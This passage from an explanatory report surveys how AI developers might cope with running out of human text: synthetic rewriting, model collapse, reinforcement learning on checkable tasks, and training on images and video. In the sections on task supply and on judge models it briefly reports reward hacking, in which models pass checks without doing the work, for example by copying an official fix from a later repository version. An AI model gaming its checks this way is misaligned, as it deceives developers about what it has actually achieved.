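with U in billions of tokens. At 10 trillion tokens it gives a loss of about 1.0. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that even a perfect predictor would have a loss of about 1.8, and Kim and colleagues put the equivalent figure near 1.9. The datasets and tokenizers differ, but probably not by enough to explain such a gap. The formula describes experiments with 100 million to 400 million tokens, and its constants would need a new fit for much larger ones.

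### Model collapse

Synthetic text could in principle be unlimited, but training on it risks losing variety. Suppose you have 1,000 cards with a different sentence on each. You draw a card at random, copy it and put it back, repeating this until you have 1,000 copies. About 37% of the sentences will be missing from the new pile. If you then make a third pile by copying from the second, more sentences disappear, and none can return. About 73% are gone after five rounds and 84% after ten, and eventually every card has the same sentence. Sentences that start out on more cards tend to last longer, so rare material is usually lost first.

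Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, named this process model collapse and demonstrated it in a language model with 125 million parameters. They trained the model on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of them, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the cycle. Later models increasingly wrote text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with errors it would never have made. For example, the fifth-generation model continued a prompt about medieval church towers by mentioning something translated into more than 100 languages. Performance fell only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles.

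The main objection is that developers keep human text when they add synthetic text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that error levels off when synthetic data is added to the existing data, whereas replacing that data leads to collapse. Simple statistical models show why. With replacement, each round adds the same amount of error, so the total after n rounds is n times the original error. With accumulation, the newest batch is only 1/n of the data and adds about 1/n² of the original error. The total is then about 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the original error, and this sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this result to a broader class of models.

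*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, concluding that some damage persists unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that larger models can suffer more. It holds the total amount of data fixed, so every synthetic example replaces a real one. A developer who has used all the available human text chooses instead between training on that text alone and adding synthetic text to it. *Position* (2025), a paper on the different meanings of model collapse, notes that when data accumulates, the error stays bounded even though the share of real data falls towards zero.

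### Synthetic text in pretraining

Even when synthetic text doesn't cause collapse, whether it helps depends on its type and on how much human text accompanies it. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. With the larger amounts of training data, models trained on one-third reworded web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone.

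Reworded pages on their own were no better than ordinary ones, and textbooks a model had written from scratch were clearly worse. The best share of reworded text was around 30%, and larger models tolerated less of it. The mixtures with textbooks showed some of the patterns that theories of model collapse predict, but those with reworded text did not. The ordinary pages were unfiltered, so the speed-up may partly come from cleaning up bad pages, many of which leading developers already remove.

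In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used a stronger comparison. They had small models turn web pages into tables, mathematics problems, tutorials or lists of questions and answers. Then they trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them rewritten. The best version averaged 17.2 across 12 benchmarks, against 13.8 for the best filtered web dataset. Rewritten text also helped models with up to 6.2 billion parameters. Rewriting with a model of 27 billion parameters worked no better than with one of about 1 billion, so producing this kind of text takes little compute.

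Part of that gain may come from the training data's resemblance to the tests. Each table came with a question and an answer, and this format raised the score on one reading-comprehension benchmark by 18.7 points. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the score fell from 9.3 to 7.7. The resemblance may also help explain why their best synthetic share was 60% to 80%, about twice what Kang and colleagues recommend. Kang's group measured loss on ordinary English text, which depends on how well a model imitates natural writing, whereas many benchmarks test how well it answers questions.

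Unlike the two earlier experiments, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) limited the supply of human text. It allowed a model with 300 million parameters only 200 million tokens of web text, and an outside model with 8 billion parameters rewrote each page up to 32 times. With all 32 versions, the loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41, the same improvement as using 1.48 times as much human text, and then appeared to level off. Joining the versions of a page into one long document raised the multiple to 1.64, and inserting written reasoning between the parts of the original page raised it to 1.80.

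At an average of 708 tokens per version, the 32 versions come to about 3.7 billion tokens, yet they helped only as much as 96 million additional tokens of human text. Replacing one human token in this experiment therefore took nearly 40 synthetic tokens. Counts of synthetic tokens greatly overstate how much they add to the supply.

### Rewording and new information

Training on a reworded page can help because a model doesn't learn everything in a page from training on it once. A second version gives the model another chance to learn the same facts, in a form that may help it generalize better. Rewording cannot add facts that were in neither the original page nor the model that rewrote it.

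Most of these experiments cannot separate that benefit from a transfer of outside knowledge. Kim and colleagues had the pages rewritten by a model from the Llama 3 family, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 75,000 times as much text as the student received. The rewriting model may have corrected errors or filled gaps in the pages. The distinction matters for the leading developers because they have no stronger model to supply such knowledge.

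In the group's earlier study, which provides the clearest evidence, Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, had it generate text without any prompt, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the original and generated text. The new model clearly outperformed the first, although all its training data derived from the same 200 million tokens. The gain did not add to the gain from ensembles, which suggests that both methods extract the same overlooked patterns from the text.

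Rewriting can also bring in new information by letting developers use text they would otherwise discard. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality dataset with rewritten pages from the lowest quality tier, the average score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. Estimates of the text supply assume that developers can use only 10% to 40% of web text, so rewriting could add to the usable stock as well as make the existing stock last longer. Any other new information has to come from people, measurements or automatic checks on a model's own attempts.

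### Code and prose

Fewer experiments cover code, and their results are broadly similar. Xu and colleagues tested masked inputs on 100 million tokens of mostly code, using settings they had tuned only for prose. The loss fell at every model size. At 1.4 billion parameters it fell 1.6%, from 0.983 to 0.967, compared with 0.9% for prose.

Code may lose its training value faster than prose when repeated. Chai and Xiong found that more predictable text loses value faster when a model is trained on it repeatedly, and the losses above suggest that code is much more predictable per token than prose. But code can replace some missing prose. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code to the training data could double the effective number of tokens, even when they tested the models only on language tasks.

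There is less evidence on rewriting for code. Kang and colleagues excluded code and mathematics from their tests, and Niklaus and colleagues used English web pages and standard English benchmarks. A major advantage of code is that a computer can run a generated program and reject it if it fails, but none of these experiments used this.

### Extending the results to leading models

The experiments with the largest savings used between 100 million and 1.6 billion distinct tokens. DeepSeek-V4 trained on over 32 trillion, at least 20,000 times as many. Kim and colleagues predict that their savings will persist at larger scales, but they base this on only four dataset sizes.

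A more basic difference is the ratio of parameters to text. Their largest model had seven parameters for every distinct token. At that ratio, 100 trillion distinct tokens would require a model with 700 trillion parameters. Training it for eight epochs, the best number for their largest model, would take about 3 × 10^30 operations, almost 7,000 times as many as Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's estimates. If training compute grew fivefold a year, reaching that scale would take five and a half years. Until then, the finding that repeating text for a few epochs does little harm is more relevant to leading developers than the limits for unlimited compute.

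If the savings did carry over in full, they would still only postpone the shortage. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, as in the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues, the delays would be:

| Method | Equivalent increase in text | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Masked inputs | 1.3 times | 4 months |
| Rewriting each page 32 times | 1.48 times | 5 months |
| Rewriting with inserted reasoning | 1.80 times | 8 months |
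| Strong weight decay | 2.29 times | 11 months |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 5.17 times | 23 months |

Some of these savings can be combined, since Kim and colleagues found that rewriting still helped when they also used ensembles. If the two savings multiplied fully, the effect would be like having about nine times as much text, which would delay the shortage by two and a half years. If demand instead grew 1.8-fold a year, as it did between Llama 3 and MiMo-V2.5, the delay would be nearly four years.

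## Experiments on learning from checkable tasks

Repeating and rewriting text can only extend what people have already written. Mathematics and programming offer another training signal, because a computer can often check an answer that nobody has written before. A test suite runs a program to check whether it works, and a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds constraint satisfaction and simulator scores to the usable signals. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, people supply problems and ways to check the answers, and the model writes the solutions it learns from.

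### One round of training

Suppose a model attempts a programming problem eight times, and two of its programs pass every test. Each passing program earns a reward of 1 and each failing program earns 0. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

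The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the two passing programs more probable and those in the six failing programs less probable, in proportion to these advantages. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model keep the process stable. The cycle then repeats with more problems.

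| Successes in eight attempts | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

When all the attempts pass or all of them fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

A model gets little information from even a useful problem for the computation it takes. If an attempt has a 25% chance of success, its result provides 0.81 bits of information on average, whether the model wrote 100 tokens or 30,000. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that reinforcement learning gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

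### DeepSeek-R1

The method nevertheless produced large gains. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek took a pretrained model, skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples, and applied reinforcement learning. To determine the reward, a program compared the model's final mathematics answers with the known ones, and a compiler ran its code against test cases. The only other reward was for separating the reasoning from the answer in a set format.

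At each of 10,400 steps the model, called R1-Zero, made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of 5.3 million attempts at about 208,000 distinct questions. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer and included more checking and backtracking, although nobody had trained it on examples of how to reason through these problems.

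If the questions averaged 100 tokens, they would total about 21 million tokens, roughly a millionth of Llama 3's training text. Compute use was also modest. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) put it at 100,000 processor-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain the same model.

### Returns to more compute

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 processor-hours studying what happens when this kind of training continues for longer. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

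R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, C the compute spent so far and A the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one set of comparisons, B was about 2 for their recipe, which means a model makes 80% of its gain by twice M and 94% by four times M. More compute adds little after that. In their largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 processor-hours closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000.

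The ceiling applies to one model, one recipe and one set of problems. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it, and a larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The experiments used extra compute for more passes over the same 53,000 mathematics problems, so they don't show how much a growing supply of problems would raise the ceiling.

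In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord is more pessimistic about cost. From OpenAI's published charts, he estimated that raising an AIME score from 20% to 80% took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. Giving a model 100 times as much compute to answer each question had the same effect. Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total training cost because it started as a tiny share of that cost. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord believed xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025, and he expected other developers to get at most one more inexpensive tenfold increase.

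Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast and that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin. Ord relied on a few charts from one company, some without numbers on the compute axis. AI systems have since solved long-open mathematical problems, so progress continued past the point where cheap scaling was supposed to end, but it is unclear how much of that progress came from reinforcement learning.

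Pretraining also limits how much models gain from reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles with a single correct solution. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more games improved faster. The best share of compute for reinforcement learning grew with the budget, but was still only 20% to 28% in their projections. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. A text shortage that held back pretraining would therefore also reduce the gains from reinforcement learning.

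### New abilities or sharper ones

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks could let progress continue long after the supply of text runs out if it builds new abilities. If it only makes a model more reliable at things the model could already do occasionally, pretraining limits how far the model can improve.

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and the original model solves one 30% of the time and the other 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easier problem 90% of the time and never solves the harder one. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one.

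In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat the original models when given few attempts at a problem, but fell behind when given many. This held in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes models more efficient at finding solutions they could already reach, but adds no fundamentally new ones.

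*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) attributes the result to lucky guesses, because a model with enough attempts can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. When the reasoning also has to be correct, the trained models score higher than the original models at every k. But guessing can't easily explain the result for code, where a program has to pass many tests. Yue and colleagues also read the original model's solutions to 25 of the hardest problems it solved on an easier mathematics benchmark, and found valid reasoning for 24 of them.

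Other experiments test whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models trained by reinforcement learning could handle longer lists of numbers and forms of solution absent from their training. *OMEGA* (2025) found much less flexibility in mathematics. Its models often scored above 69% on the separate skills they had practised, but usually failed problems that required two of those skills together and stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

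*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying both in that order to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. The models performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the test problems that mixed them, even with 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning then had no effect on two of the models.

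The third model, Gemma, improved from 0% to 48% on a single attempt. According to its logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before training, which was enough for reinforcement learning to start. A few worked examples could do the same for the other two models, which had failed to improve. After 100 examples of mixed operations, one of them solved 6% of the test problems on a single attempt, and reinforcement learning raised that to 45%. Its pass@64 rose from 18% to 48%, so it could now solve problems that it had failed to solve in 64 attempts.

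*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar dependence on examples. Reinforcement learning extended a model's skill from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if the model had already trained on some two-part examples.

Experiments on larger models also show both effects. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. Its pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51% on a planning task it had rarely solved, but fell on AIME 2024. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning brought some correct moves that had less than a 5% probability into the model's top three choices, but it also strengthened wrong moves on hard puzzles.

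Together, these results suggest that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities step by step, provided that the model sometimes completes the next step by chance. If so, pretraining is more a starting point than a fixed limit, and the choice of training problems matters a great deal.

### The supply of tasks

Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use training environments. These are simulated workplaces, such as a code repository or a copy of a shopping site, where models attempt tasks. Barber and Denain report that buyers want tasks a model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time. A model with a 2% success rate has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, but only a 15% chance in eight. Developers may drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time, so they need a steady supply of harder ones.

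Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each. According to SemiAnalysis, a replica of a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a high-quality copy of a product like Slack at around $300,000. Barber and Denain also cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, more than twice the number of questions R1-Zero trained on.

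Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that buying cheap tasks is a false economy, because a developer spends about $2,400 of compute on each task. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits from this argument. The estimate is based on 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens, at $15 per million tokens, and five uses of each task. Mechanize cites DeepSeek-R1 for the 64 attempts, but DeepSeek reported 16. With 16 attempts, the compute cost falls to $600 per task, which is still comparable to the price of many tasks.

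Checks can be unreliable however much is spent on them. A model learns whatever earns the reward, including ways to pass the check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In a coding task, for example, a model may find the official fix in a later version of the repository and copy it. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and said that achieving it takes many rounds of testing. They also had trouble expanding production without losing quality, mainly because supervising experts is harder than finding them. Human labour, which now goes into writing tasks and checks, therefore remains a bottleneck.

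### Tasks made automatically

Building new problems from old ones can reduce that labour. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two mathematics problems so that the answer to the first becomes part of the second. The combined problem can still be checked automatically because the original answers are known. In principle, 50,000 problems could form 2.5 billion ordered pairs. The method also makes easy problems useful again, because combining them makes them harder. If a model solves each of two problems 90% of the time, it would solve the pair only about 81% of the time, assuming independent errors.

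Models trained on these pairs did much better on chains of three problems:

| Model size | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The test closely resembles the training, so the gains probably overstate the improvement on ordinary mathematics, though scores on standard tests also rose. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports the general approach, finding that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while practicing the skills separately may not be enough for combined tasks. Joining problems gives a model more practice at long solutions but does not add subjects missing from the original set.

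### Work without an automatic check

Much valuable writing has no answer key, so the usefulness of this training also depends on whether skill at checkable tasks carries over. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and both improved at mathematics. On many other tests, including some of knowledge and planning, one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems made the Qwen model better at code but not at everything else. Improvement in mathematics therefore does not reliably predict improvement elsewhere, and even these tests have scoring rules, which business memos and novels lack.

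When a task has no exact check, developers can use another model to judge the answers. DeepSeek did this for general requests in the final version of R1, using 66,000 pairs of answers to train a model that scored helpfulness. It used these scores in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training could lead to reward hacking, where the model learns to raise its score without giving better answers. It did not use such judges for mathematics and code. Training can therefore extend to tasks without an exact check, but for a shorter time and with more risk of reward hacking.

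### Images and physical work

A computer can test a program in a copy of its working environment and restore that copy exactly before the next attempt. Thousands of attempts can run at once. Visual judgement often lacks an exact test, since no simple program can decide whether a generated video looks natural or a room is well lit. But some visual questions have definite answers, such as the length of a side in a diagram. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved a vision model's single-attempt results on mathematics problems with pictures, as it did for text.

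In training on checkable tasks, being able to check the result matters more than whether the input is text or images. Barber and Denain describe growing commercial demand for office tasks to train on, some of which a model performs by looking at screenshots and clicking. A grader can check the finished spreadsheet or the final booking, so this multimodal work also benefits from the method. Code is only partly checkable, because a test suite can confirm that it runs but not that its design is good.

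This method is harder to apply to physical work. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts had each taken a robot one minute, they would have required about ten years of robot time. A thousand robots could finish in four days, so the number of attempts alone doesn't make this impossible. But somebody or something has to reset the task after each attempt, for example by retying a shoelace or refilling a cup, and mistakes can break equipment. Some results are easy to verify, such as whether a parcel reached the right bin, but a camera may not show whether a screw is tight. Practice in simulation avoids much of the resetting and damage, though a robot can then learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

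### The "era of experience"

David Silver, who led work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, base a broader forecast on this kind of learning. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) reports their argument that progress from human data alone is slowing and that AI systems should learn from their own interactions. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* describes the three eras they distinguish: simulation, which includes AlphaGo; human data, which includes GPT-3; and experience, which began in 2024 with AlphaProof. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, learned by interacting with a formal proof checker and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

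Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn continuously over long periods, act in digital or physical surroundings, and receive rewards from the effects of their actions instead of from human ratings. Sutton made the same case in *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), a talk for the Canadian research institute Amii. Like those who predict a shift toward multimodal and embodied tasks, they consider human data a limited resource, but their remedy applies to text and code as much as to robots.

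Go programs eventually learned without any human games, which makes the forecast more plausible. Shen and colleagues argue that language models can't yet do the same. A model with random parameters would almost never write a correct proof, so it would receive almost no rewards. The model must first learn enough from human text for some of its attempts to succeed. Long projects pose a related problem, because an agent that learns only whether a month of work succeeded gets at most one bit of feedback. Experience can replace human data fastest where attempts require few resources and reliable feedback comes quickly, which for now favours mathematics and software over robotics.

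## Experiments that train on text, images and video together

Developers short of text could also train their models on images and video. Visual data might make a model better at reading, writing and reasoning, so video could replace the missing text. Developers would then use far more video, but progress in language would not have to slow. Alternatively, visual data might leave language ability unchanged but produce visual skills that are valuable in themselves, which would be closer to the predicted shift toward multimodal tasks.

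Developers usually build commercial multimodal models by attaching a visual component to a finished language model, so most of these models can't be used to test how visual training data affects language ability. In most of the experiments below, researchers instead train models from scratch, so they can vary the visual data and measure the effect.

### Adding video to a text model

Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of web text alone, and others on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of visual data. All the models used 1.5 billion parameters per token. They compared the models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 13 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

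On unseen web pages, the model trained on text and raw video did slightly better than the text-only model. The model trained on text, video, captioned images and recorded navigation did slightly worse than the text-only model, and the one trained on text and captioned images did worst. On a private collection of notes that differed more from the training text, all three mixed models did worse than the text-only model, though the one trained on text and video was again the best of the three.

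Tong and colleagues suspected that the captions, rather than the images, worsened text perplexity, because captions differ from ordinary web prose. They tested three sets of captioned images and found that perplexity worsened more when the captions were less like the web text. Three sets is a small sample, but the explanation fits the result for raw video, which had no captions.

The video model had processed twice as many tokens as the text-only model and predicted text about equally well. This is weaker evidence against a benefit from video than it seems, because a model this small would gain little even from new text. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, doubling the text from 520 billion to 1.04 trillion tokens would lower perplexity by only about 2.4%.

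A smaller experiment is more informative. Tong and colleagues trained models on combinations of text and visual data, with 0 to 100 billion tokens of each. Visual data hardly changed text performance. By contrast, the same constants imply that another 100 billion tokens of text would cut perplexity by about 14% for a model trained on only 25 billion text tokens. The model's design may have contributed to the small effect of visual data, because it processes text and visual tokens with partly separate parameters. This protects language from interference but could also limit what language gains from vision.

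### Replacing the pictures with blanks

Adding captioned images to a training set adds text as well as pictures. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the two in *More Than Seeing*. At the Chinese company Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, they trained pairs of models on 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of image-text data. Both models in each pair received the same captions in the same order, but one received blank padding of the same length in place of the images. The models had between 71 million and 3 billion active parameters (those used to process a given token).

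On ordinary text, the two models' losses never differed by more than about 0.13%, and the average difference was close to zero. Average scores on 15 language benchmarks were also nearly the same. This suggests that pictures did not make up for missing text, since the models trained on them would otherwise have done better.

Images did help with the text that accompanied them. Without images, the loss on that text was 3.4% higher at the smallest compute budget and 8.1% higher at the largest, which was about 24 times as big. In the fitted trend, this gap grows 1.8-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. Larger models therefore make better use of images.

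Training on images also helped somewhat with spatial problems posed entirely in words. The largest model averaged 44.3% on these with images in its training and 39.9% with blanks. The gains were steady throughout training in locating objects, following routes and planning sequences of moves. In Blocksworld, where a model reads a description of stacked blocks and writes out the moves to rearrange them, the scores were 27.6% with images and 21.0% with blanks. In spatial relations, geometry and physical common sense, the average difference during training was at most 0.6 points in either direction.

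The size of the spatial benefit is uncertain. It was 3.6 points for the model with 128 million active parameters, about 1.2 points for two larger models and 4.4 points for the largest. The blank-image models also improved with scale, from 15.1% to 39.9%, so most of the spatial skill came from training a bigger model on more text.

In an earlier paper, *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, the same group (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added image-text data equal to 10%, 20% or 30% of the text. They estimated that models trained on these mixtures needed about 5%, 10% and 17% more total compute to match the text loss of a text-only model. With the 30% mixture, the compute used on ordinary text fell by about 10%, so the image-text data replaced a little of that text. The later test with blanks suggests that this reduction came from the words in the image-text data. Some of those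 words came from whole web documents with pictures, which Tong and colleagues had left out, and this may explain why the words helped here.

### When images interfere with text

A larger set of experiments found a modest cost. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, ran 268 experiments on text, images and sound, with models of 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters. They extended the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues to mixed data. For the text loss of a model trained on text and images, without repetition, their formula becomes

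L = E + A/(N × e^(cs))^α + B/(D × e^(vs))^β

where N and D again stand for parameters and text tokens, and s is the share of training tokens that are images. The constant c measures how much images reduce the capacity available for text, and v measures how much they help or hinder learning from it. A positive v would mean that images act like extra text. The fit gave −0.46 for c and −0.56 for v.

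With a trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, s is about 0.09. Adding the images then has the same effect as removing 50 billion text tokens and 4% of the parameters. This raises each of the two avoidable penalties by less than 2%, so the loss changes little.

Differences in training may explain why Khandelwal and colleagues found interference where the Tencent group found almost none. The Tencent group trained its models to predict only words. Khandelwal and colleagues trained theirs to predict the tokens of each image as well, so images competed for the models' capacity. All of their images also came with captions, the kind of data that did worst in the tests by Tong and colleagues.

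Images also lose their value quickly when repeated. A second pass over the same images was worth 63% as much as new images, and a third pass 23%. Even unlimited repetition would be worth only twice the original set, compared with 16 times for text in experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues. Part of the difference may come from the type of model, since Khandelwal and colleagues cite evidence that their architecture overfits more readily on repeated text too. This rapid loss of value hardly matters for ordinary video, because the supply is huge, but it would matter a lot for scarce recordings if they behave the same way.

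### Learning from pictures of pages

One experiment did find that visual data improved language scores. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, took existing models and continued their pretraining on a collection of scientific papers. One version of each model read text that software had extracted from the papers. The other saw images of the same pages and learned to predict the next patch of the page. Both versions then had identical post-training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions in text form, they scored as follows:

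| Starting model | No papers | Extracted text | Page images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 77.8% | 76.2% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 75.1% | 74.9% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 27.5% | 30.2% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 39.7% | 43.9% | 47.1% |

Training on page images gave better results in every case and needed about 20 billion tokens, compared with 80 billion for the extracted text. The advantage was largest on test material with many figures, equations and tables, and it disappeared on material that was mostly plain text. This suggests that text extraction loses information that the images keep.

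These images are pictures of human writing, so we can infer little from the result about video of streets or kitchens. The result is more relevant to the supply of text, because scanned books, textbooks and technical reports may be more useful as training data than their extracted text suggests, and developers could get more out of existing documents.

### Video as a substitute for missing text

There is little evidence so far that video can replace text as training data. A developer who runs out of text could probably add video without much damage to a model's language ability, but the model would probably not get much better at writing or programming. The gains in these experiments were in spatial reasoning or came from pictures of documents.

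None of these experiments, however, used a very large model that had already trained on all the usable text several times, which is the situation that prompted the hope. A direct test would train a model on a fixed amount of text until more passes stopped helping, then add video and see whether the model improved further at prose and code. Visual data might help more at that point, because the alternative would be another pass over the same text. The benefit might also appear only in larger models, as it partly did for spatial reasoning.

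These experiments used far less compute than leading models. The longest runs by Tong and colleagues used about 10^22 operations, counting six per active parameter per token. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) puts the pretraining of Kimi K2.5 at about 10^25, roughly a thousand times as much. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about 50,000 times the compute of Tong and colleagues' longest runs. The effect of images on text loss stayed near zero across the range of model sizes the Tencent group tested, which makes a sudden reversal less likely, but that range ends far below commercial scale.

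### Visual skills from general training

There is a stronger case that visual data is itself a source of progress. Tong and colleagues tested whether general data could replace specialized examples in training models to answer questions about images. They trained one model on 100 billion tokens of such questions, and others on 20 billion tokens of questions plus 80 billion tokens of either video, captioned images or plain text. All of the mixed models did better than the one trained only on questions, including the one given unlabelled video.

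They found the same pattern in predicting physical scenes. The model takes four frames from a moving robot's camera and a movement written as text, then generates the view that should follow. To plan a route, a program samples many sequences of eight movements, uses the model to predict the final view from each, and searches for the sequence whose final view looks most like a picture of the goal. The researchers scored each route by how far it strayed from the recorded one.

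A model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation recordings and 50 billion tokens of general video planned better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation recordings. With the total fixed at 200 billion tokens, performance levelled off once navigation data made up 1% of the mixture. Most of the ability therefore came from general training, and a small amount of navigation data was enough to apply it to the task. The model also responded sensibly to ordinary-language commands it had never seen as actions, such as to get out of the shadow.

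This suggests that abundant video can help with embodied tasks, but navigation is a favourable case because any video of a walk or a drive shows how the view changes as a camera moves through a scene. Navigation also involves no grip or contact force. In addition, no robot drove the planned routes.

Training on text helped with vision more than the reverse. For any fixed amount of visual data, adding text improved the images the models generated. At 10^21 operations, a model trained on both scored 0.622 on a test of following detailed image descriptions, against 0.598 for a model trained only to generate images. Some of this gain probably comes from understanding the written description better. Khandelwal and colleagues, however, found that text helped their models understand images but interfered with generating them. Either way, visual models also depend on text, so a text shortage would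 affect them too.

### How much visual data larger models need

To find out how the need for data grows, Tong and colleagues chose several compute budgets and trained models of different sizes at each one, giving the larger models fewer tokens. The best model at each budget shows how a developer should divide additional compute, C, between parameters, N, and training tokens, D. They obtained these relationships:

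| | Best number of parameters | Best number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Language | N grows as C^0.47 | D grows as C^0.53 |
| Vision | N grows as C^0.37 | D grows as C^0.63 |

Dividing the exponents in each row shows how the data needed (D) grows with model size (N). For language, D grows as N^(0.53/0.47), or N^1.13. For vision, it grows as N^(0.63/0.37), or N^1.70. The ratio of visual data to text therefore grows as N^0.57. Increasing a model from 1 billion parameters to 100 billion raises that ratio by a factor of 100^0.57, or about 14. Increasing it from 1 billion to 1 trillion raises the ratio by a factor of about 51.

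A developer who trains a single model on the right amount of text will undertrain its vision. Providing enough visual data makes training far more expensive than language alone requires.

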